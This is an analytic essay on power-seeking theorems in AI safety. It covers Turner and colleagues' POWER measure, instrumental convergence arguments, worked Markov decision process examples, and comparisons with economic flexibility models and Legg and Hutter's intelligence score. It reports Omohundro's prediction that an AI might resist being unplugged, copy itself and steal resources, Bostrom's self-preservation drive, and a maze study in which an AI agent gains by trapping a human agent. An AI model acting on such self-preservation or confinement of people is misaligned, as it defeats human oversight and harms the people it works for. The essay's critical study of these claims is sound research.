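# Power as average achievable value, and what power-seeking theorems show about capable systems

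## Rewards, policies and the claim that power helps with most goals

Some artificial intelligence researchers define power in a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea and proved theorems about it to clarify a dispute. Some researchers expected highly intelligent machines to seek resources and influence for almost any objective, possibly at human expense. Others thought this expectation came from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most goals, though "most" has to be interpreted carefully.

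The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar measure for machine intelligence. It also sums performance over a great many tasks, but it scores an agent, while the definition of power by Turner and colleagues scores a situation. Deciding whether the theorems apply to intelligent systems in general, as this similarity might suggest, requires distinguishing what a system can do from what it is trying to do.

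### A town with a one-way ferry

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards). For example, the *states* could be five places in a small town: a home, a square, a bakery, a swimming pool and an island. In each state, a driver's *actions* are to stay or to take any route out, and each action takes an hour. Roads join the home to the square, and the square to the bakery and the pool. A one-way ferry runs from the home to the island.

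The *transitions* are the list of where each action leads from each place. They can involve chance: if the pool road floods one day in ten, then taking it leads to the pool with probability 0.9 and leaves the driver in the square with probability 0.1. The word "Markov" means that only the present place and the chosen action matter for what comes next. How the driver got there makes no difference. (The flood can stay out of the arithmetic from here on.)

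Turner and colleagues leave the driver's goal out of this description of the environment so that they can hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. They represent the goal separately as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. For a keen swimmer, it might assign 1 to every hour at the pool and 0 to every hour elsewhere. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The swimmer's policy would be to drive from home to the square, drive from the square to the pool, and then stay there, and it would also specify an action for each place the swimmer doesn't plan to visit.

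To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. The value of a policy from a given state is then

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states that the policy leads through. (With chance in the picture, one takes the expected total.) The *optimal value* of a state is the highest such total that any policy can obtain from it.

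Starting from home, the swimmer gets no reward for the first two hours, spent at home and in the square, and a reward of 1 every hour after that. The discounted total is γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.5 when γ = 0.5. No other policy does better, so these are the optimal values of home for this reward function.

Suppose the swimmer also likes the beach on the island, at 0.6 an hour. The ferry gets there one step sooner than the car gets to the pool, so the total for the island is 0.6γ/(1 − γ), which is 5.4 when γ is 0.9 and 0.6 when γ is 0.5. A farsighted swimmer therefore drives to the pool, and an impatient one takes the ferry. The choice switches at γ = 0.6, even though the town and the swimmer's tastes stay the same. Results about power often come with a condition on the discount rate because options with late rewards are worth little to an agent that gives the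 future little weight.

The same calculation works for a driver who cares only about the bakery, or one who would rather stay at home. A driver at the square can still get anywhere, even to the island by way of the home, but a driver on the island cannot leave. So for a sufficiently patient driver, every reward function that ranks some other place above the island has a higher optimal value at the square than on the island. The formal definition of power builds on this comparison by averaging optimal value over reward functions and then making two small corrections.

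The optimal value of 8.1 follows from the map, the reward function and the discount rate. It doesn't depend on whether anyone drives the car or whether anyone in the town can swim.

### Means that serve almost any end

The idea that some means help with nearly every goal is older than the theorems. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. His stock example was a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that unless the robot was designed very carefully, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He reasoned that being switched off would stop it from playing chess,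 and that space, time, matter and energy help with "almost all goals".

The usual name for this idea, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, and its most quoted wording come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that several instrumental values can be identified that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these can be thought of as forms of power. Self-preservation, for example, keeps an agent from losing all power to pursue its goals.

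Bostrom noted exceptions. An agent with access to good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and better technology may require more resources than it returns. But he also thought that very modest goals could have large consequences. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that there were 32, provided that it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

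### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's thesis joins two claims with the word "implying", which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad uses himself as an example of how one can accept Goal Realization without accepting Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

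In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the same distinction between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to seek. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources along the way would just delay the milk. I think this example differs from Bostrom's paperclip example in one assumption, rather than contradicting it. Any detour sets the milk machine back because its goal is to be quick, whereas Bostrom stipulates that the extra checking has no downside.

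Some people reply that the costs of acquiring power would be so low for a superintelligence that they would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low has already assumed something about what the agent wants. That seems logically right, but it leaves open whether the costs would in fact be low for the goals that real systems turn out to have.

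A Markov decision process handles part of this difficulty. The optimal value of starting from home already accounts for the hours on the road, and the rewards can reflect anything else the driver dislikes along the way, so an optimal policy heads for the square only if the trip is worth it under that reward function. But the model gives no reason to think that a given system follows an optimal policy for any reward function. To infer "this machine will drive to the square" from "the square is better than the island for most goals", one must assume that the machine has a goal, that the square serves that goal better than the island does, and that the machine selects its actions, competently enough, by how well they promote that goal.

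Each of these authors makes such an assumption. In the first minute of the talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal, which makes the premise true by definition. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), is a conditional that begins "If your goal is to play good chess". Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it picks the strategy with the best probability-weighted average outcome by its own judgment. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" but points out that it does not restrict the agent's goals. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent "highly intelligent agents" and leave extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn to later work.

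Bostrom makes the connection through intelligence, by which he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals and to act accordingly. This is plausible for an agent that already has final goals. But intelligence makes an agent better at pursuing goals without making it pursue them in the first place, and Bostrom does not claim otherwise.

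Omohundro argues that machines of any design would end up as goal-maximizers. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will spend its time and energy travelling in circles. He says a theorem from economics implies that an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility, and he infers that a self-improving machine would remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved that way. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this type. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. The argument also assumes an agent that already has preferences and acts on them, as the traveller does. It might explain how an agent with inconsistent goals becomes consistent, but it doesn't apply to a machine that pursues no goal.

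### The route planner and the van

Gallow asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, then sets the question aside for the sake of argument. A simpler case is enough to make the distinction.

Two machines operate in the town with the ferry. One is a route planner on a phone, which returns the best way to any address from wherever the phone is. The other is a self-driving van on its way to the swimming pool. The van can find the pool from anywhere on the roads and will turn round after a wrong turning, but it can't handle any other address. The planner has *broad ability*, meaning that it does well on many goals when someone gives them to it. The van is engaged in *goal pursuit* in the ordinary sense, since it selects its actions because they bring it closer to the pool.

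Now someone starts to load both machines onto the ferry. If the van can represent where the ferry goes, it has a reason to drive off the ramp, because it can't reach the pool from the island. The planner has no such reason. Once its phone has been carried across, it correctly reports that there is no route to any address in town. The move has eliminated almost everything anyone could achieve from the phone's location, across all the goals the planner excels at, and nothing in the planner works to prevent this.

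The planner can be described as having a goal, such as giving correct directions, but any behaviour maximizes some reward function. The description is useful only if it predicts something new, for instance that the planner would skew its answers today to get easier questions next week. An ordinary route planner doesn't do this. With a more complicated machine, the answer may be far from obvious, and one would have to test for it.

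The distinction alone is not very reassuring, because connecting the planner to the van's steering and typing in an address would produce a machine with the planner's range and the van's persistence. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can substitute for human labour.

### Power as an ability

Turner and colleagues base their notion of power on what philosophers call the *dispositional* view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A disposition exists even when nothing triggers it, so a cyclist who is asleep is still able to ride to the station. In political theory, the textbook chapter *Power* similarly defines the basic sense of the word as a capacity to affect some feature of the world, and separates "power to" from "power over". The formal work is about "power to". Turner and colleagues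 illustrate it with money, which helps with many goals, and with physical restraint, which hinders most of them.

Defining power this way has a drawback. Gallow remarks that if power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, as free birthday candles are. That definition also doesn't imply that one agent's gain is another's loss. The theorems have more content because they connect power to the layout of an environment, specifically to how many places an agent can still reach and whether it can come back. Even so, they treat power as an ability, and the intelligence score that Legg and Hutter proposed also measures what a system achieves across many tasks when it faces them. The theorems were meant to describe cases like the van at the ferry ramp. The planner is a harder case because, if power and intelligence are both averages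 over goals, it is unclear what theorems about power imply for a system that is intelligent only in that sense.

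## An eight-state environment: computing power by hand

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definition of power with a deterministic environment with eight states, small enough to solve by hand. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right, or step into a terminal state, which it can never leave. Going left takes it through an entry state to a pair of states, one upper and one lower. Going right takes it through a separate entry state to another such pair.

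The two pairs differ by one arrow. On the right, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely or move between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower state, but the upper state has no arrow back to itself, so an agent that moves up has to come back down on the next step.

In the terminal state, the agent has no choices left. In the lower left state, it can stay or alternate. In the lower right state, it can do either of those or move up and settle there. A sensible measure of power should rank the lower right state above the lower left, and both above the terminal state.

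### From average value to POWER

The natural first attempt is to take the optimal value of a state and average it over reward functions:

V\*(s, γ) = average over R of V\*\_R(s, γ)

Here V\*\_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, which is drawn from a probability distribution D that determines how much weight each goal gets. One could estimate the average by drawing many reward functions from D, finding the best policy for each, and averaging the total discounted rewards. In the worked example, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

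This *average optimal value* has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: a reward of 1/2 on every step adds up to 5 when γ is 0.9 and to 50 when γ is 0.99. The formal measure, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, corrects both:

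POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*\_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards a perfect agent could get at each step, starting with the next one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and it converges as γ approaches 1.

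### Three states worked out

In the terminal state every future reward is the same number, so their weighted average is that number at every discount rate. The number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

From the lower right state, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of the two right-hand states has the higher reward. Its reward per step is therefore the larger of two uniform draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger one averages ∫₀¹(1 − x²)dx = 2/3. (The same calculation for the best of n draws gives n/(n + 1).)

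The lower left state takes a little more work. If the lower state has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If the upper state is better, the agent should alternate, which puts it in the upper state on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and in the lower state on steps 2, 4, 6. After rescaling, the upper state's reward has a weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the lower state's a weight of γ/(1 + γ). A single expression covers both cases:

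[larger of the two rewards + γ × reward of the lower state] / (1 + γ)

The larger reward averages 2/3 and the lower state's reward averages 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | 1.11 | 5.79 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
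| Lower right | 1.17 | 6.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The POWER of the lower left state falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. An impatient agent values only the next step, for which the left-hand pair is as good as the right-hand pair. A patient agent also values later steps, and it must spend every second step in a state it likes less.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches that ceiling if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and can stay there. With eight uniform draws, the ceiling is 8/9, or about 0.89. The start state's POWER is about 0.81 for a very patient agent. Such an agent could stay permanently in any of four states, which alone would give 4/5, and the option of alternating between states on the left adds a little.

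They also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. In the town with the one-way ferry, the home and the square are an hour apart in both directions. For a driver with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of the home and the square can differ by at most 0.01. The limit doesn't apply to the square and the island. For a patient agent, large differences in POWER must come from moves it can't easily undo.

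### A position with a perfect occupant

The formula takes the best policy for each reward function and then averages the results. If the agent instead had to commit to one policy before learning its reward function, all eight states would tie. Every state's reward averages 1/2, so every policy would average 1/2 per step from every state. The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 comes entirely from choosing the policy after the reward function is known.

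POWER therefore describes a position, on the assumption that a perfect agent occupies it. Consider a vault full of useful things behind a keypad. Some policy enters the right code, and an optimal policy enters it whenever the contents are worth having. So the spot in front of the keypad has high POWER, and it has the same POWER whether the system standing there knows the code or has no way of finding it. (Turner and colleagues also define *suboptimal POWER*, which uses the policies that a given system would actually produce.)

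### Which goals go into the average

The ranking of the three states depends on the distribution D. Suppose D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 to the terminal state and 0 to every other state. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the lower right state has a POWER of 0. The start state also has a POWER of 1, because the terminal state is one step away.

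A less extreme distribution can also reverse the order. If, with probability p, the agent cares only about the terminal state, and otherwise its rewards are uniform draws as before, then the terminal state's POWER is p + (1 − p)/2 and the lower right state's is (1 − p) × 2/3. These are equal when p is 1/7. When p is larger, the dead end has more POWER than the state with all the choices.

Independent draws also make POWER depend on how finely a modeller divides the environment into states. If the modeller redescribed the right-hand pair as ten states, each with its own loop and one step from all the others, POWER there would rise from 2/3 to 10/11, though the environment itself hadn't changed. Turner and colleagues don't claim that any one distribution is correct. Their theorems compare each distribution with all the versions of it that swap which states get which rewards, and their claims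 about "most" reward functions refer to those swaps.

Turner explained on the podcast AXRP that the idea of averaging over arbitrary goals, most of which hardly anyone would hold, grew out of earlier work on side effects. He and two colleagues had penalized an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of randomly generated goals. The agent then took a slightly longer path rather than shove a box irreversibly into a corner, although nobody had told it that the box mattered. Turner said that at first he had no formal explanation for why random goals should track damage that people care about, and he studied power partly to find one. His informal explanation was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can no longer achieve any of its possible goals, and a faster agent is better at most of them. In follow-up work in larger environments, a single random goal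 was enough for the penalty to work. If abilities weren't correlated in this way, an average over arbitrary goals would be a poor guide to how well an agent could achieve the goals people have.

### Counting reachable states instead

*Information-theoretic empowerment* is another measure of an agent's control, and it does not require choosing a distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues, following Salge and co-authors, define it as the maximum possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing another, so empowerment is high when the agent's actions can determine what it will observe. In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about in n steps.

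In the eight-state environment, assuming the agent can tell the states apart, the terminal state has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, since the agent can only be in one place. The lower right and lower left states each have an empowerment of 1 bit, because from either one the agent can be in either of two places after any number of steps. Empowerment doesn't reflect that an agent on the left can't remain in the upper state, because it depends on where the agent could be at one moment, not on the paths it could take over time. POWER differs between the two states at every discount rate above 0.

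Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment on these grounds, using small environments of their own. In one, a state's empowerment has one value for even n and another for odd n, so it has no limit as n grows. In another pair of environments, two states have equal empowerment for every n, although only one of them lets the agent control an early reward and a later reward independently. They also object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that empowerment doesn't depend on how much the agent values later rewards. They concede that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by counting whole trajectories rather than single moments.

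The criticism is fair for patient agents moving through a Markov decision process. But POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution D, and the one-in-seven calculation shows how much that choice can matter. Empowerment can't rank a dead end first just because a favoured goal lies there.

### Menus and uncertain tastes

Economists were averaging a maximum over possible tastes forty years before Turner and colleagues did. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and a single option from it later. For example, a traveller might have to book one of three restaurants for tomorrow night. One serves only soup, one serves only curry, and one serves both. If she knew which dish she would want, the third restaurant would be no better for her than the one that served only that dish. If she isn't sure,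 she may strictly prefer the third.

Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, describes such a person as having uncertain beliefs about her future tastes, which leads her to favour larger menus. In the formula for Kreps's model that Sadowski gives, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) × max of uₛ(x) over the items x in A

where each s is a possible future taste, μ(s) is its weight, and uₛ(x) is how much a person with that taste would enjoy item x. If the traveller thinks soup and curry equally likely to appeal, and a meal is worth 1 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, the single-dish restaurants are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 1.

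This has the same form as average optimal value. The menu corresponds to the state, the items to the policies available from it, and the tastes to reward functions. Both take the maximum before averaging, so adding an option can never lower the result.

But the two formulas have different purposes. Kreps showed that if a person's choices among menus satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if by this formula. An economist would infer the tastes and weights from her behaviour. Turner and colleagues stipulate the distribution D instead of inferring it from behaviour, so they avoid a problem with the economic models. Doubling the enjoyment from one taste and halving its weight leaves the value of every menu unchanged, so, as Sadowski notes, choices among menus can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. The models therefore need something extra. Sadowski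 lets choices depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enlarge the set of things people choose between, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique.

The *indirect utility* of a menu is the utility of the best item on it for a given taste. Nehring (1999) works out which axioms make someone who is unsure of her future taste maximize the expected value of this quantity. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, write that economists since Kreps have read a preference for flexibility as a sign that someone anticipates uncertain tastes, and they characterize when her anticipations match what she later chooses. Computing POWER does not imply that the agent is uncertain about its future goals. A machine built only to win at chess might never have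 another goal, but one could still compute the POWER of its situation by averaging over a thousand other goals. The result would give the machine no reason to keep those goals achievable.

Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a smaller menu. Someone on a diet may choose a restaurant without desserts because she expects to be tempted. POWER excludes this preference because it assumes a perfect agent, which can always ignore an option it doesn't want. That assumption is reasonable for an optimal policy but much less so for an agent that might use its extra options badly.

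### Mazes with one agent and two

Hand calculation stops being practical after a few states, but a computer can sample many reward functions, solve for a policy under each and average the results. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, did this for grid mazes, again with uniform rewards between 0 and 1. In a maze with 31 open cells, POWER for a single agent with γ = 0.01 was highest at the junctions, where the agent has the most cells to choose from on its next move. For agents with long planning horizons, POWER was concentrated in fewer places, towards the centre.

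They then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. They trained the human agent first, finding an optimal policy for each of its sampled reward functions while the AI agent moved at random. Next they froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them, again for many reward functions. Finally they computed how well each agent would do on average from each of the 961 possible arrangements of the two in the maze. For the human agent this isn't strictly an average of optimal values, because its policies were trained before the AI agent had learned anything.

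The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so knowing one agent's goal would tell an observer nothing about the other's. Even so, arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. With γ = 0.1, the human agent had a POWER of 0.680 in a certain cell when the AI agent stood in a corridor, and 0.653 in the same cell when the AI agent stood at a junction. Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern *instrumental misalignment-by-default*. They measured it by the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all arrangements, and repeated the measurement under a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell:

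| Discount rate | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation comes from how the rewards were drawn, not from rivalry over the best positions. The agents may share a cell, so neither can keep the other out of a junction. Harris and simonsdsuo note in a footnote that they drew rewards for each *arrangement* of the two agents, not for each cell, so when the AI agent takes a step, the human agent faces an entirely new set of rewards for the cells around it. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, its POWER would not have depended on the other's position, and the correlation across the 961 arrangements would have been exactly zero.

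A small calculation illustrates how rewards of this kind might produce the negative correlation. Suppose the human agent looks one step ahead and has two moves. If the AI agent can't move, the human agent picks the better of two arrangements, which is worth 2/3 on average. If the AI agent also has two moves, and the human agent can't predict which it will make, then each of the human agent's moves leads to one of two arrangements at random. The better of these two gambles is worth about 0.62 on average. One agent's freedom to move can therefore reduce the value another can achieve, but this effect depends on the second agent's reward being sensitive to where the first one stands.

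When the agents cannot share a cell, they can physically block each other. This weakened the negative correlation for short-sighted agents, because both now did worse side by side and so both gained from keeping apart, but it made the correlation more negative for far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest, and the human agent's was low, in a few arrangements where the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was two steps from being able to block the exit. The effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

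In political theory's terms, this is closer to "power over" than anything in the eight-state environment, since one agent gains from a position that lets it confine another. But the reward scheme probably contributes too. The AI agent's rewards depend on where the human agent is, so trapping the human agent gives the AI agent control over half of every arrangement. An agent that cared only about its own location would gain only a clear path from the blockade. The human agent was also unusually easy to trap, because it followed a fixed policy it had learned alongside a randomly moving companion. And the correlations compare how good the arrangements are for each agent, averaged over goals. They don't measure how often an agent with a particular goal blocked the other.

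Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, a handful from hundreds of runs. They add that real rewards are sparser than uniform draws. They also found that when both agents had identical rewards, their POWER agreed perfectly, so having two capable agents in one maze isn't enough to create conflict. Turner and colleagues, whose definition includes only one agent, write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

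## The universal intelligence measure: the same average used to score a system

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of human intelligence and distilled them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula that gives any agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

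The agent, π, is any rule that turns the history so far (observations, rewards and past actions) into a next action. An environment, μ, receives those actions and sends back observations and rewards. The set E contains all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the *reference machine*. The score Υ (a capital upsilon) is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards over all environments in E, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

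E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. For example, the expected answer to 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

In one of their example environments, someone tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and can expect a total of 1/2. An agent that guesses at random can expect 1/3. The agent doesn't know the rules at the start and has to work out from its rewards which guesses earn them. If the coins were biased, it would have to notice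 that too.

The formula puts no condition on what happens inside the agent π, which could be a learning algorithm, a list of stored answers or a person pressing buttons.

### From a chess computer to AIXI

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess and badly at everything else. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small and Deep Blue's score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten this learner takes the action that has brought the most reward so far, and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity simple enough for it to exploit.

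The crude learner considers only the next reward. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, it can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down in the following round gives sixteen times the reward of resting in that round. The crude learner mostly rests, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs. In general, such an agent scores higher.

The highest-scoring agent is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI first gives every computable environment a probability based on its simplicity. It then updates those probabilities on its history and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can score higher if AIXI's starting probabilities and the score's weights come from the same reference machine. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

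### Comparing the two averages

Universal intelligence and POWER both average performance over many goals, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Universal intelligence | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | An agent | A position in an environment |
| What varies | Whole environments, each with its own rewards | Reward functions in one environment |
| Who acts | The agent itself | A perfect optimizer for each reward function |
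| How goals are weighted | By simplicity, 2^(−K(μ)) | By a chosen distribution D |
| How the agent gets the goal | It learns the goal from rewards | It has the goal in advance |

The difference in the last row changes the average even for the best possible agent. Suppose there are just two equally weighted environments, each with a left and a right button. Only the left button gives rewards in one, and only the right button does in the other. The correct button gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, for a total of 1. An optimizer given the goal in advance always gets 1. An agent that has to find out which environment it is in can only guess in the first round. It can then work out the correct button from whether it got a reward. It gets a total of 1 if it guesses right and 1/2 if it guesses wrong, so it averages 3/4.

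POWER corresponds to the first calculation because it picks the best policy for each goal and then averages, while universal intelligence corresponds to the second because it holds the agent fixed and averages over goals. A low universal intelligence score might therefore mean that an agent is bad at the tasks or bad at discovering what they are. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this ambiguity when they discuss intelligence tests for animals, where the experimenter also has to convey the task through rewards. They considered giving agents their goals in words, but thought this assumed too much about a machine's command of language.

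### POWER for an imperfect system

POWER assumes that whoever is in a given position acts optimally, so the spot in front of the vault's keypad has high POWER even for a system that can't find the code. In a talk transcribed on the Alignment Forum, Turner (TurnTrout) gave a similar example: someone faces a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot, and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate them all. He proposed asking instead how well *you* could achieve many different goals.

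*Suboptimal POWER* is a formal version of this question. It uses a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best policy the system knows about. To calculate it, one draws a reward function R from D, gets the system's policy pol(R, γ), and lets that policy take one step from s to a new state s′. Then

suboptimal POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × average over R of the value of pol(R, γ) from s′

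where the value is the discounted total that the policy actually achieves under R. (When γ is 1, one takes a limit.) If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the position that offers more power depends on the system. From the left-hand position, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. The right-hand position has an astronomical number of actions. Two of them each lead to their own terminal state, and all the others lead to a third. If each terminal state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent can choose the best of three on the right, worth 3/4 on average, and the best of two on the left, worth 2/3. But an agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions. For that agent, the right-hand position is worth only 1/2, so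 it has more power on the left.

The eight-state environment from the previous section shows the effect of the system and the position together. Suppose an imperfect chooser picks the better of the available plans 80% of the time and the worst plan otherwise, and then keeps to its choice. In the lower right state, the better of the two rewards averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so the chooser scores 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The table gives scores for four systems when γ is 0.9:

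| Position | Perfect chooser | Right 80% of the time | Ignores the goal | Always picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Lower right | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each column compares positions for a single system, so it measures how much power each position gives that system. Each row compares systems in the same position, so it measures their ability. Universal intelligence resembles a row, except that it covers all computable environments and the agent has to learn the goals from rewards.

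Turner drew this connection in the discussion after his talk. Ben Pace asked how to tell which policies a given agent could find. Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by Legg and Hutter's measure or a more common-sense one, and giving it many reward functions. He thought its average performance would be a good way to quantify the agent's power.

Daniel Filan objected that a trained system often has no place to put a reward function. An agent trained to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its network, but the agent is "not manifestly a function of a goal". Turner agreed that this would matter to anyone who tried to implement the measure, but defended the measure as a conceptual tool. The suboptimal POWER of such a system depends on how the modeller imagines giving it other goals. Retraining the agent for each reward function would produce very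 different numbers from leaving it as it is and seeing how well its fixed behaviour serves each one.

### What a system scores if it ignores the goal

In the table, the system that ignores the goal scores exactly 1/2 everywhere, like the agent in the previous section that had to commit to a policy before learning its reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that a uniformly random policy also gets the mean reward when rewards are independent and identically distributed. The general result for any fixed policy, however elaborate, is a consequence drawn here and not one of their theorems. Let p(s) be the share of its discounted future that the policy spends in state s. Then its score is

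average over R of Σ p(s) × R(s) = Σ p(s) × (average of R(s))

= 1/2 × Σ p(s) = 1/2

The first line holds because the policy, and so each share, is the same for every reward function. The second holds because each state's reward averages 1/2 and the shares add up to 1. To do better, a system must spend more time in a state when that state's reward is high, so its behaviour must depend on the reward function.

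The two machines in the town with the ferry score differently on this average. The self-driving van heads for the swimming pool whichever reward function is used to score it, so it scores 1/2 from every location, even though it pursues a goal. The route planner gives different directions for different goals, so it scores well from the square, provided that somebody follows its directions. A high average therefore requires a system to respond to the goals it is given, but not to have a goal of its own.

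The result depends on how the goals are distributed. If most of the reward functions in D favoured the pool, the van would score well without responding to anything.

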